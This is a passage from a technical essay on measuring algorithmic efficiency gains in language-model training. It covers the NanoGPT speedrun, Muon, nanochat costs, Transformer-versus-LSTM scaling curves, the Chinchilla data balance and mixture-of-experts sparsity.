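Applying the procedure repeatedly brings the strengths to between about 0.7 and 1.1. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications, which chips do fast, and adds less than 2% to the running time, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, an archived copy of the project page where Muon first appeared.

That project is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, switching to Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a gain of 1.26x. Within two weeks, two more records, one from refining Muon and one from spreading its extra work across the chips, brought the gain from Muon to about 1.6x. A later project, *modded nanogpt remixed*, compared Adam and Muon on one tuned model and found a similar gain of 1.7x, with training times of 10 minutes 15 seconds for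 Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds for Muon. According to the speedrun's project page, Muon needs about 1.5 times less data. Some people cite a figure of about 2x, for instance in the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

METR (2026), in a note on the speedrun, points out that the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. Kimi K2 was trained with a modified version that adds a safeguard against instability. Adoption by two developers is good evidence that Muon works at that scale, but it does not show by what factor Muon improves efficiency there.

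In one test at a larger size, the speedrun's contributors scaled up their whole October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233 instead of $576. This was a 2.5x gain, while the records of that date were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the original small model. The two tests had different targets and the recipe included much more than Muon, so the drop is only weak evidence that part of the gain shrinks with scale.

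Short runs can also make a useful change look ineffective. djdumpling (2026) writes in *modded nanogpt WR* that several newer optimisers failed in the speedrun because they rely on slow averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the whole run is shorter than that. The same optimisers might work in a much longer training run.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the speedrun must train a model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change the network, the optimiser and the code but not the data. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show statistically that the average loss meets the target. The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Training it took 45 minutes.

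Each record has to beat the complete recipe before it, so the successive speedups multiply exactly to the total, unlike gains from separate ablations. By March 2026 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a total speedup of 31x. In June, Wang (2026) reported that AI-driven research by a group called Recursive_SI had cut the best time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, bringing the total speedup to about 35x.

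The six largest steps among the first 21 records all came in 2024.

| Record | Main change | Minutes | Gain | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, October | New activation function and normalisation in attention | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47x | Architecture |
| 2, June | Rotary encoding and a tuned learning rate | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43x | Architecture and tuning |
| 12, November | Software for restricted attention over long texts | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43x | Sparsity and utilisation |
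| 9, November | Extra shortcuts between layers | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32x | Architecture |
| 3, October | Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26x | Optimiser |
| 6, October | Muon's extra work spread across chips | 15.2 → 13.1 | 1.16x | Utilisation |

Lower precision contributed less. The one early record that changed only the number format gained 1.05x.

Most of the total speedup came from doing less arithmetic. By early 2025 the training time had fallen 15-fold, and the number of training tokens had fallen almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Gundlach (2026) estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that everything other than fewer operations added only about 1.1x over the whole contest. He cautions that the original code already ran efficiently in 2024, which left little room for improvements of that kind. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a later account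 by a participant, attributes about 19 seconds of savings to machine learning and 9 to engineering, a larger share for engineering than in Gundlach's estimate.

Gains per record have clearly shrunk:

| Records | Period | Minutes | Total gain | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | May to November 2024 | 45 → 5.03 | 8.9x | 22% |
| 12 to 21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.03 → 2.93 | 1.7x | 6% |
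| 21 to 77 | February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 → 1.43 | 2.1x | 1.3% |

(A change in the timing rules added a few seconds to record 21.)

Progress over time has slowed less than these averages suggest, because records have come more often. The last row still works out to about 1.9x a year. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled that the contest had seemed to have no gains left after the first 15x, but more followed.

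METR's note helps explain the slowdown. It sorts the records by where their ideas came from, a classification made with help from an AI model. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries gave 6.7x of the 31x, adapted techniques gave 3.0x and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6x. The early contestants mostly updated an old recipe, which can be done only once. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. If Muon accounts for 1.26x of the 1.6x, all the later inventions together gave about 1.3x in 14 months, far less than updating the recipe had.

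Useful changes have also become harder to find. djdumpling and two classmates tried about two dozen and found one that worked. It removes the part of each attention output that repeats information the token already carries, and the model learns how much to remove for each attention head. This lowered the loss enough to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled steps, saving about 0.6 seconds. According to djdumpling, the other changes failed because a replacement has to beat a component that experts have tuned for months, while an addition only has to beat having nothing there.

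AI agents have also found it hard to make gains. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents working on a related contest that allows changes only to the optimiser and a few settings. In about 10,000 runs over two weeks, they reduced the number of steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

The speedrun's yearly rate of gain depends on which years one counts. From the first record to March 2026, it was more than 6x a year. But many of the techniques date from between 2019 and 2024, and the original model was a copy of a 2019 design, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6x a year. This figure better reflects the pace of discovery, but it may still be too high for larger models because contestants tune their recipes to one model size and one target. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, agrees that some of its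 methods are unlikely to scale.

### From GPT-2 to nanochat

Karpathy's nanochat project sets a harder target and lets the data change. Its *Leaderboard* ranks training recipes by how quickly they beat the largest GPT-2 model (1.6 billion parameters) on a combined score from 22 tests. OpenAI trained that model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the time. In January 2026, Karpathy reported a better score after about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73 (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year.

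Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough split of the 600x:

- 6x from cheaper hardware
- 5x from better learning algorithms
- 2.5x from systems work, meaning more efficient use of the chips
- 8x from better data

He presents this as a guess that he did not check in detail. Without the hardware, about 100x remains, or 1.9x a year. The learning algorithms alone would come to about 1.26x a year.

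The share of the gain that comes from systems work is especially uncertain. Gundlach looked at an earlier reproduction of GPT-2, which Karpathy trained in 2024 for $672. After allowing about 10x for cheaper hardware and 3x for fewer operations, he attributed the remaining 2.25x or so to more efficient use of the chips, close to Byrnes's guess. But he warns that some of his inputs could be off by a factor of four, which might leave no gain from chip efficiency. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707x total speedup since GPT-2 on fixed hardware. Whitfill puts savings in operations at 1.6–1.7x a year, similar to Gundlach's rate, so his total implies a much larger gain, something like 20x, from running the operations faster.

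Gains from data are also hard to separate from gains from algorithms. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses text filtered for educational value, which should help on tests of knowledge. But OpenAI probably also trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. Gundlach suspects that much of the apparent gain from data comes from avoiding such repetition and choosing a better amount of text for the model's size.

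### Techniques outside the ablations

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues had ablated only six techniques, though the field has produced more than 40. The commenter listed fifteen from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including a compressed form of attention, training the model to predict several tokens at once, and a version of Muon. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques were outside the study's scope because it ends in the first half of 2023, as does the study by Ho and colleagues.

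The reply is fair for the 22,000x figure, since later inventions cannot explain earlier progress. But it doesn't establish how much algorithms have improved since 2023. A longer list of techniques wouldn't either, because the total depends on how much their gains overlap. If each of the fifteen techniques gave a 1.2x gain, together they would give 15x with no overlap. With as much overlap as the four Transformer changes had, they would give about 8.5x based on the individual training runs, and only 1.9x based on the fitted curves.

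The speedrun is some evidence that the ablations missed some gains even before 2023. Gundlach calculates that his own paper's results imply a gain of 2.85x between 2019 and 2023 for models of this size, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.8x. He thinks that tuning to the benchmark explains part of the gap, but that the paper probably also left out some innovations. Byrnes first guessed that learning algorithms had gained 3–5x beyond the gains from the Transformer and from a later correction to the balance of model size and data. After reading objections to his first draft, he raised this to about 10x since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.

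## Experiments across training scales: the Transformer and the balance of data and parameters

To test whether a gain grows with training scale, researchers train each method at many sizes, fit a scaling curve to the results and compare the curves. An ablation at a single size cannot show this. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM and the Transformer this way to see whether scale could explain the gap between their small-scale total gain of about 76x and the historical 22,000x.

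### Why a steeper curve gives a growing gain

Suppose an old method and a new one both follow power laws above the same floor L∞:

old: L − L∞ = A_old × C^(−α)

new: L − L∞ = A_new × C^(−β)

To find the gain, set the two losses equal. If the new method uses compute C, the old one needs

C_old = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

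When the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is a constant. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), which proposes a new sparse design, works through this case. It assumes that the new design and an ordinary mixture of experts share their exponents, and the multiplier then comes out the same at every loss. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with C. (Written in terms of the old method's compute, the exponent becomes 1 − α/β, but the relationship is the same.)

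Suppose α = 0.06, β = 0.09, and the two curves cross at 10^12 FLOP. Since β/α is 1.5, a new-method run of k × 10^12 FLOP matches an old-method run of k^1.5 × 10^12 FLOP.

| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^9 | 0.1x |
| 10^12 | 10^12 | 1x |
| 10^14 | 10^15 | 10x |
| 10^16 | 10^18 | 100x |
| 10^18 | 10^21 | 1,000x |

Nobody improves the new method between one row and the next. A researcher who tested it only at 10^10 FLOP would throw it away.

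The derivation holds only if both methods have the same loss floor. If the old method had a higher floor, it could not reach some of the new method's losses with any amount of compute, and the gain at those losses would be infinite. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor separately for each of their designs and got a value close to 1.9 every time. Droppo and Elibol also found that LSTMs and Transformers share a floor in speech modelling (*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, 2021).

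### The scaling runs

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Modern Transformers, and Retro Transformers, in which they reverted the four components that changed after 2017. Instead of using attention, an LSTM carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models learned from the same collection of web text, with 40 training tokens per parameter, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

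The LSTM follows a strong recipe from 2017 and has one layer because two layers did worse at every size. The team also removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In one test, removing it lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

They then fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

| Design | Exponent | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
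| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor), and 29 times as much at a loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor). The rounded values in the table give 6.8 and 25 times instead. With these exponents in the formula, the gain grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

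The two Transformers have almost the same slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer components as a constant gain. They also found little difference in slope between the SGD and AdamW optimisers. If the 0.004 gap between the two Transformers' exponents is real, a millionfold increase in compute would nearly double the Modern Transformer's lead over the Retro one. The same increase in compute would multiply the Modern Transformer's lead over the LSTM by more than 200.

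### The balance of data and parameters

The other growing gain comes from correcting a mistake in how Kaplan and colleagues divided training compute between model size and data. In their fits, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, developers should therefore train a model about five times larger on about twice the data.

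In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training data should grow at roughly the same rate. The corrected rule is named after their model, Chinchilla. According to later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the original rule was wrong because Kaplan and colleagues used small models and a warm-up period of constant length at the start of training, and left embeddings out of the parameter count. Embeddings are the numbers that represent each token, and they make up a large share of a small model's parameters.

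To put a value on the correction, Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's formula for the loss as the truth and calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule would waste. Their equations give these allocations:

| Training compute | Kaplan's rule | Corrected balance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.01x |
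| 10^21 | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7x |
| 10^24 | 1,200 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4,000 billion tokens | 18x |

Kaplan and colleagues' largest models had 1.5 billion parameters and their largest dataset 23 billion tokens, which puts the top of their range at roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Near this range, a rule with the wrong exponents can still give nearly the right balance of parameters and data, and a slightly wrong balance loses little efficiency. The error grows beyond that range, and by 10^24 FLOP the rule gives a model almost 30 times too large, trained on a thirtieth of the data it should have.

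Correcting Kaplan's rule helps only developers who used it, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear what rule the developers followed. Developers who have already adopted the right balance of data and parameters get no further gain from it, however large their next training run is.

### Rebuilding the total for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023 and extended their curves to that scale. There, the Retro Transformer is 1,309x more efficient than the LSTM. They attribute 352x to a Transformer that still follows Kaplan's rule and 3.7x to correcting the balance of data and parameters. A further 2.6x covers the gains they treat as constant, which come from newer Transformer components and an estimated 2x from mixture of experts.

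| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the corrected balance | 3.7x | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms, which add. By this measure, 88% of the total depends on scale.

The total of 3,360x is smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the difference. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, 3,360x is about 2.1x a year. But Ho and colleagues extrapolated over only nine years. Over that shorter period, 3,360x is 2.5x a year and 22,000x is 3.0x a year, which is rather close agreement for methods this different.

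The result is very different for a developer who never used more than 10^18 FLOP in a training run. At that scale, the published curves show the Retro Transformer to be about 60x more efficient than the LSTM, and the constant gains raise the total to about 160x. This developer would have gained 60x by switching to the Transformer in 2017 and then only 2.6x over the next six years, or 17% a year.

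### How far to trust the extrapolation

Nobody has trained an LSTM near the scale this comparison requires. Matching the Retro Transformer's 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take an LSTM run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest LSTM in the experiment had 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, so it used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The comparison therefore extrapolates the LSTM's curve by another eight orders of magnitude and the Transformer's by about five. Even the 29x gap seems to rely on the fitted line, since the LSTM's curve reaches that loss only at around 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

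Epoch AI's Anson Ho, reviewing an earlier version of the paper, objected to extrapolating that far because the degree of scale-dependence could itself change with scale. He also wanted someone to repeat the experiment with more compute, and he had the impression that a shortage of compute had kept the runs small.

Over this distance, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and tilted the curve around it, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The second test is too harsh, because it also changes the predicted losses at scales where the team had measured them. But even the first range includes 22,000x, so the 6.5x shortfall may not need an explanation.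 The ICML 2026 version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, twice the current one.

The two parts of the calculation also come from curves of different steepness. The 3.7x comes from Hoffmann's formula, which implies an exponent of 0.154, while the Transformers in the new experiments have an exponent of about 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in tokenizer and training data. Their exponent is close to the values of 0.092 to 0.106 found in a study that used the same tokenizer and similar data.

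#### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time on plain LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might change the slope or narrow the gap, as happened with SGD and Adam.

The experiment's short texts and its training procedure may have distorted the comparison in opposite directions. Kaplan and colleagues, who used contexts of 1,024 tokens, found that LSTMs match Transformers on tokens early in the context but fall behind on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues used only 128 tokens, which probably made the LSTM look better than it would on long documents. But their training procedure passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder for an LSTM to learn what to remember beyond that span.

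A modernised LSTM can match Transformers at much larger scales. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Their xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Transformer at every budget they tested. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were nearly the same, 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. These exponents describe total loss, with no floor subtracted, so they can't be compared with 0.067 and 0.093. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and they tested on contexts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute.

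This result shows that a model can carry a summary forward from token to token without having a shallow scaling curve. It does not show that the plain LSTM scales as well, because the xLSTM borrows much from the Transformer, including its alternating layers and the ability to process a whole text in parallel during training. The 352x figure is specific to the LSTM in the comparison, and a different recurrent design could have made it far smaller.

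#### Evidence from larger and unrelated runs

Some evidence for a large Transformer gain comes from outside these experiments. Sanderson and colleagues reexamined the translation results in the original 2017 Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of 23x. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a group of convolutional networks that together used 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of 52x. Combining several networks takes a lot of compute to get a good score, so the second figure probably overstates the gain. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of about 90x over a plain LSTM for the smaller Transformer. The translation results are lower, but the task was different and the rivals were newer designs than the plain LSTM.

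Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 77x at 2017 compute levels and compare it with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 60x, but the first version of Ho and colleagues' study gives only 7.2x. Droppo and Elibol's speech models better support the basic claim that the Transformer's advantage over older LSTMs grows with scale, because there too the Transformer had the steeper curve. The evidence as a whole makes this claim quite likely, but it is not enough to estimate the advantage at 10^22 FLOP even to within a factor of ten.

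### Progress depends on the reference method

Once a gain depends on scale, a yearly rate of progress has no meaning without a reference method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same recipe every year and more and more compute. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year. Measured against a dense Transformer, one that uses all its parameters for every token, they have the same 2x advantage every year, and the rate of progress is 0%. (The second rate would be somewhat above zero if the mixture-of-experts gain also grows with scale.)

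The 63% comes almost entirely from the growth in training compute, which has been about 4.1x a year for notable models. If the gain grows as compute to the power 0.33, as it does for the Retro Transformer, it rises by 59% a year. With the Modern Transformer's exponent of 0.39, it rises by 73% a year.

Both ways of measuring effective compute describe the same models, so they have to predict the same losses. If a developer trains a Modern Transformer with 4.1 times as much compute as last year, effective compute grows 4.1x measured in Transformer compute and 7.1x measured in LSTM compute. The exponent is 0.093 for the Transformer but only 0.067 for the LSTM, so both measures predict that the loss above the floor falls by 12%.

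A forecaster who applies the 7.1x figure from the LSTM comparison to the Transformer's curve will wrongly predict a 17% fall, because this counts the benefit of the steeper curve twice.

The choice of reference model can change a headline figure just as much in recent work. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model that matches a GPT-3 model from 2020 on a set of standard tests with about 20 times less compute. Its advantage is 1.8x over a standard Transformer that the same team trained with current methods.

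### One discovery or a growing multiplier

Whether the Transformer counts as a one-time or a repeated gain depends on whether one counts discoveries or measures the multiplier.

The Transformer is a single event in 2017 if progress is counted by discoveries. On this view, more of the progress since then came from larger training runs than historical estimates suggest. That part of measured progress would stop if training runs stopped growing, even if researchers worked as hard as before.

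Describing the growing multiplier as repeated progress requires keeping the LSTM as the reference indefinitely. It also requires tying the rate of progress to the growth of compute, because the progress would not continue without it. This description is legitimate for the past but awkward for forecasting, because nobody is choosing between a Transformer and an LSTM for next year's model. The first description, in which the Transformer is a one-time discovery with a scale-dependent gain, is better for forecasting. The corrected balance of data and parameters is also a one-time discovery of this kind.

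Scale-dependence cannot fully explain recent progress. In a 2026 post, Anson Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependence does.

It is also unclear what past scale-dependent gains imply for future progress, and Forethought gives arguments in both directions. If past progress at a fixed budget was slower than people thought, future progress at a fixed budget may be slower too. But larger training runs could also make new methods worth using that looked useless at smaller scales, and past rates would then be a poor guide to how many such methods there are. Larger runs also make these methods easier to recognise. In Forethought's example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it.

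For scale-dependent gains to repeat, researchers would have to keep finding changes that steepen the curve. Chen and colleagues claim to have found some. Their most effective method, model growth, starts with a shallow network and adds layers partway through training. Its gain over a standard Transformer was 1.55x at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8x at 1.2 × 10^21. The larger run used eight times as much compute as any in the original fit, and its result still matched the predicted curve. A smaller change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an early block, produced a gain of 1.25x at 10^20 FLOP that also grew with scale.

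These gains grow much more slowly with scale than the Transformer's. Chen and colleagues project that the advantage from model growth will reach 2.7x at 10^25 FLOP, so increasing compute by five orders of magnitude would multiply that advantage by about 1.7. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the same increase multiplies the Transformer's lead over the LSTM by almost 90. Chen and colleagues also note that improvements to the constant are more common than improvements to the exponent. They count the Muon optimiser as an improvement to the constant, citing work that found it about 40% more efficient than AdamW across scales when developers adjust its settings correctly for each size.

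## Sparsity: using only part of a model for each token

Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a fixed 2x gain. Other researchers have estimated gains of 7x and 20x that grow with compute. The estimates differ partly because the researchers ran their comparisons differently and partly because mixture-of-experts designs have changed a great deal since 2023.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

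A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces them with layers that each contain many separate networks, called experts. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. A small matrix called the router turns the token's vector into one score per expert.
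2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. Each chosen expert processes the vector.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. These get the most training, which makes the router favour them even more, while the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, often by adding a penalty to the training loss when the experts' workloads are uneven.

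*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the dimensions of Ling-mini-beta, a pilot for Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, from which its total and active parameters can be calculated. Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 384, or 2.4 million parameters. A layer has 384 ordinary experts and one shared expert, which together have about 908 million parameters. In each layer, a token uses 12 of the ordinary experts and the shared one, or about 31 million parameters.

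The model has 20 layers, and the published totals fit if one of them has an ordinary feed-forward network. The other 19 then hold 17.3 billion parameters in experts, of which each token uses 0.58 billion. Attention, the routers and the ordinary layer add about 0.26 billion that every token uses. The total is 17.5 billion parameters, of which about 0.85 billion, or 4.9%, are active for each token. The model is therefore 30-fold sparse by number of experts but only 21-fold sparse by number of parameters.

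### Why estimates of the gain range from 2x to 20x

Gundlach and colleagues based their 2x figure on papers whose results varied. One reported a gain slightly below 2x, another reported substantially less, and a third reported larger gains but without a controlled comparison at equal compute.

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula for the efficiency gain from sparsity. It predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token. They tested this by training a sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, and the final losses of the two models were within about 0.01 of each other. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0.

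The 20x figure comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran over 100 experiments and fitted separate loss curves for sparse and dense models. The curves do imply roughly that gain. One recommended sparse model, with 1 billion active parameters, has a predicted loss of 2.491 after 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and a dense model would need about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 19 times as much compute, to match it. The researchers expect the gain to exceed 40x beyond 10^25 FLOP.

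Much of the gap between 2x and 7x probably comes from better designs. Older models typically had a few large experts, while newer ones have hundreds of small ones. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of only 2.05x at 10^22 FLOP for a model with two of eight experts active, each with an inner width equal to the model's width. So 2x may be about right for the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, which ends in 2023, but too low for later models. Forethought also argues that the true gain is larger than 2x and grows with compute.

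The gap between 7x and 20x is harder to explain. The two figures apply to different amounts of compute, and the gap is wider when they are compared at the same amount. At 10^20 FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives only about 4.5x for a model that uses one expert in 32. Krajewski and colleagues used sparser models, with 64 times as many parameters in each expert layer as a token uses. At that sparsity, the formula gives 5.5x, still far below 20x.

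Tuning may explain more, because Tian and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, whereas the earlier study, they point out, used the same settings throughout. A badly tuned dense model would make the sparse one look better. On the earlier study's dense curve, loss above the floor falls slowly with compute, with an exponent of only 0.063, so if that part of the dense loss were 5% too high, it would inflate the gain by a factor of 2.2.

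The 20x figure also depends on extrapolation. The largest sparse models in that study had 3.7 billion total parameters and trained on at most 130 billion tokens, or less than 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The dense model in the comparison would need 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The 7x figure has better support because a company trained both models at roughly the relevant scale, although it is based on a single pair and the company builds sparse models.

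The result can even reverse depending on what researchers hold equal. In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and concluded that sparse models lose their advantage over dense ones above a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues explain that large models in such a test are undertrained, which hurts sparse models more. When each type is trained with its best balance of parameters and data, the sparse model performs better at every compute budget, and its lead grows as the budget increases.

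*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier formulas and finds that some omit the size of the experts and others do not treat active parameters separately.

### How the gain grows with sparsity

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0% to 98% of their experts inactive, on budgets of 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss when their total size was not limited. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same compute could process more training tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five budgets.

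These results are losses, not compute-equivalent gains. One reading of the curves in Abnar and colleagues' appendix, which has circulated online, puts the gain at 3x for 8-fold sparsity and 6x for 30-fold sparsity. Two points are not enough to tell how the gain continues. With s as the sparsity, both of these curves pass through them:

power law: gain = 3 × (s/8)^0.52

logarithmic: gain = 3 + 2.27 × ln(s/8)

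Each doubling of sparsity multiplies the gain by 1.44 under the power law. Under the logarithmic curve, it instead adds about 1.6 to the gain, so the percentage increase gets smaller with each doubling.

Tian and colleagues' formula provides a third curve. If A is the share of experts in use, then at 10^22 FLOP and with the best expert size it simplifies to

gain = (A + 0.0163)^(−0.65)

(This takes logarithms of compute to base 10 and of expert size to base 2, which reproduces their published 7x.)

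| Sparsity | Power law | Logarithmic curve | Fitted formula at 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3x | 3x | 3.6x |
| 30-fold | 6x | 6x | 7.0x |
| 64-fold | 8.9x | 7.7x | 9.4x |
| 256-fold | 18.5x | 10.9x | 12.6x |

One point in favour of the power law is that it gives a gain of almost exactly 1x for a dense model, as it should. The logarithmic curve gives a negative number for a dense model, so it could only describe models that are already quite sparse. But even if a power law fits from 1-fold to 30-fold sparsity, the gains could still flatten at higher sparsity.

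For a fixed amount of compute, the fitted gain from sparsity levels off as the model gets sparser. At 10^22 FLOP, the constant 0.0163 keeps the gain below about 14.5x, even with infinitely many experts. This limit rises with compute because the exponent grows by 0.076 for every tenfold increase. For a model using 3.1% of its experts, each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by about 1.26.

None of these curves is reliable at 256-fold sparsity. The sparsest models that Tian and colleagues tested used 0.8% of their experts, or about one in 128, and were trained with at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Abnar and colleagues stopped at one in 50. Their loss formula implies a gain of about 19x at 256-fold sparsity and 10^20 FLOP, if active parameters shrink in proportion to active experts, which is close to the power law's estimate. But the formula explained only 68% of the variation in loss among their sparsest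 models, which they had left out of the fit, compared with 99% among the models in the fit.

### What limits further steps

Sparse models save arithmetic but not memory. Ling-mini-beta takes up 35 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while the dense model it matched takes up 12. A developer with little memory may therefore prefer a denser model. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, more sparsity helped only until too few parameters were active for each token. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, a dense design was best for most training budgets. The best sparsity for a given total size also fell as the budget rose.

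The chips must also exchange more data. Large models spread their experts over many chips, so each token's vector must be sent to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. FLOP counts don't include this communication, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their gains may not translate fully into shorter training time. Krajewski and colleagues timed one small model and found that splitting each expert into 8 parts worked better than splitting it into 16, because the extra time spent on routing outweighed the benefit of the lower loss.

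The arithmetic needed for routing grows with the number of experts. By Abnar and colleagues' method of counting, Ling-mini-beta's routers use about 6% as much arithmetic as the experts they choose. With ten times as many experts and the same number active, this would rise to 60%. Developers would then need a way to choose experts that takes less arithmetic.

More experts also make it harder to train each one well. In Ling-mini-beta, an ordinary expert processes on average one token in 32, so its parameters receive a noisier training signal than those of a dense model. Tian and colleagues found that sparse models need larger batches for this reason. Poor load balancing raised the loss and reduced the benefit of splitting experts into smaller ones. They also cite a 2022 study by Barret Zoph and colleagues in which the gains from adding experts diminished sharply beyond 256, though better routing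 might change that threshold.

A shortage of training text can also limit the gains from sparsity. Under Tian and colleagues' formulas, a model with 7.8% of its experts active should be trained on about 320 billion tokens at 10^22 FLOP, compared with 180 billion for a dense model. A dense model would need about 3.6 times the compute to match the sparse model's loss, and would then also need about 320 billion tokens. Sparse and dense models therefore need about the same amount of text to reach the same loss, but a developer who has run out of good text can't easily use the compute saved by sparsity to train a better model.

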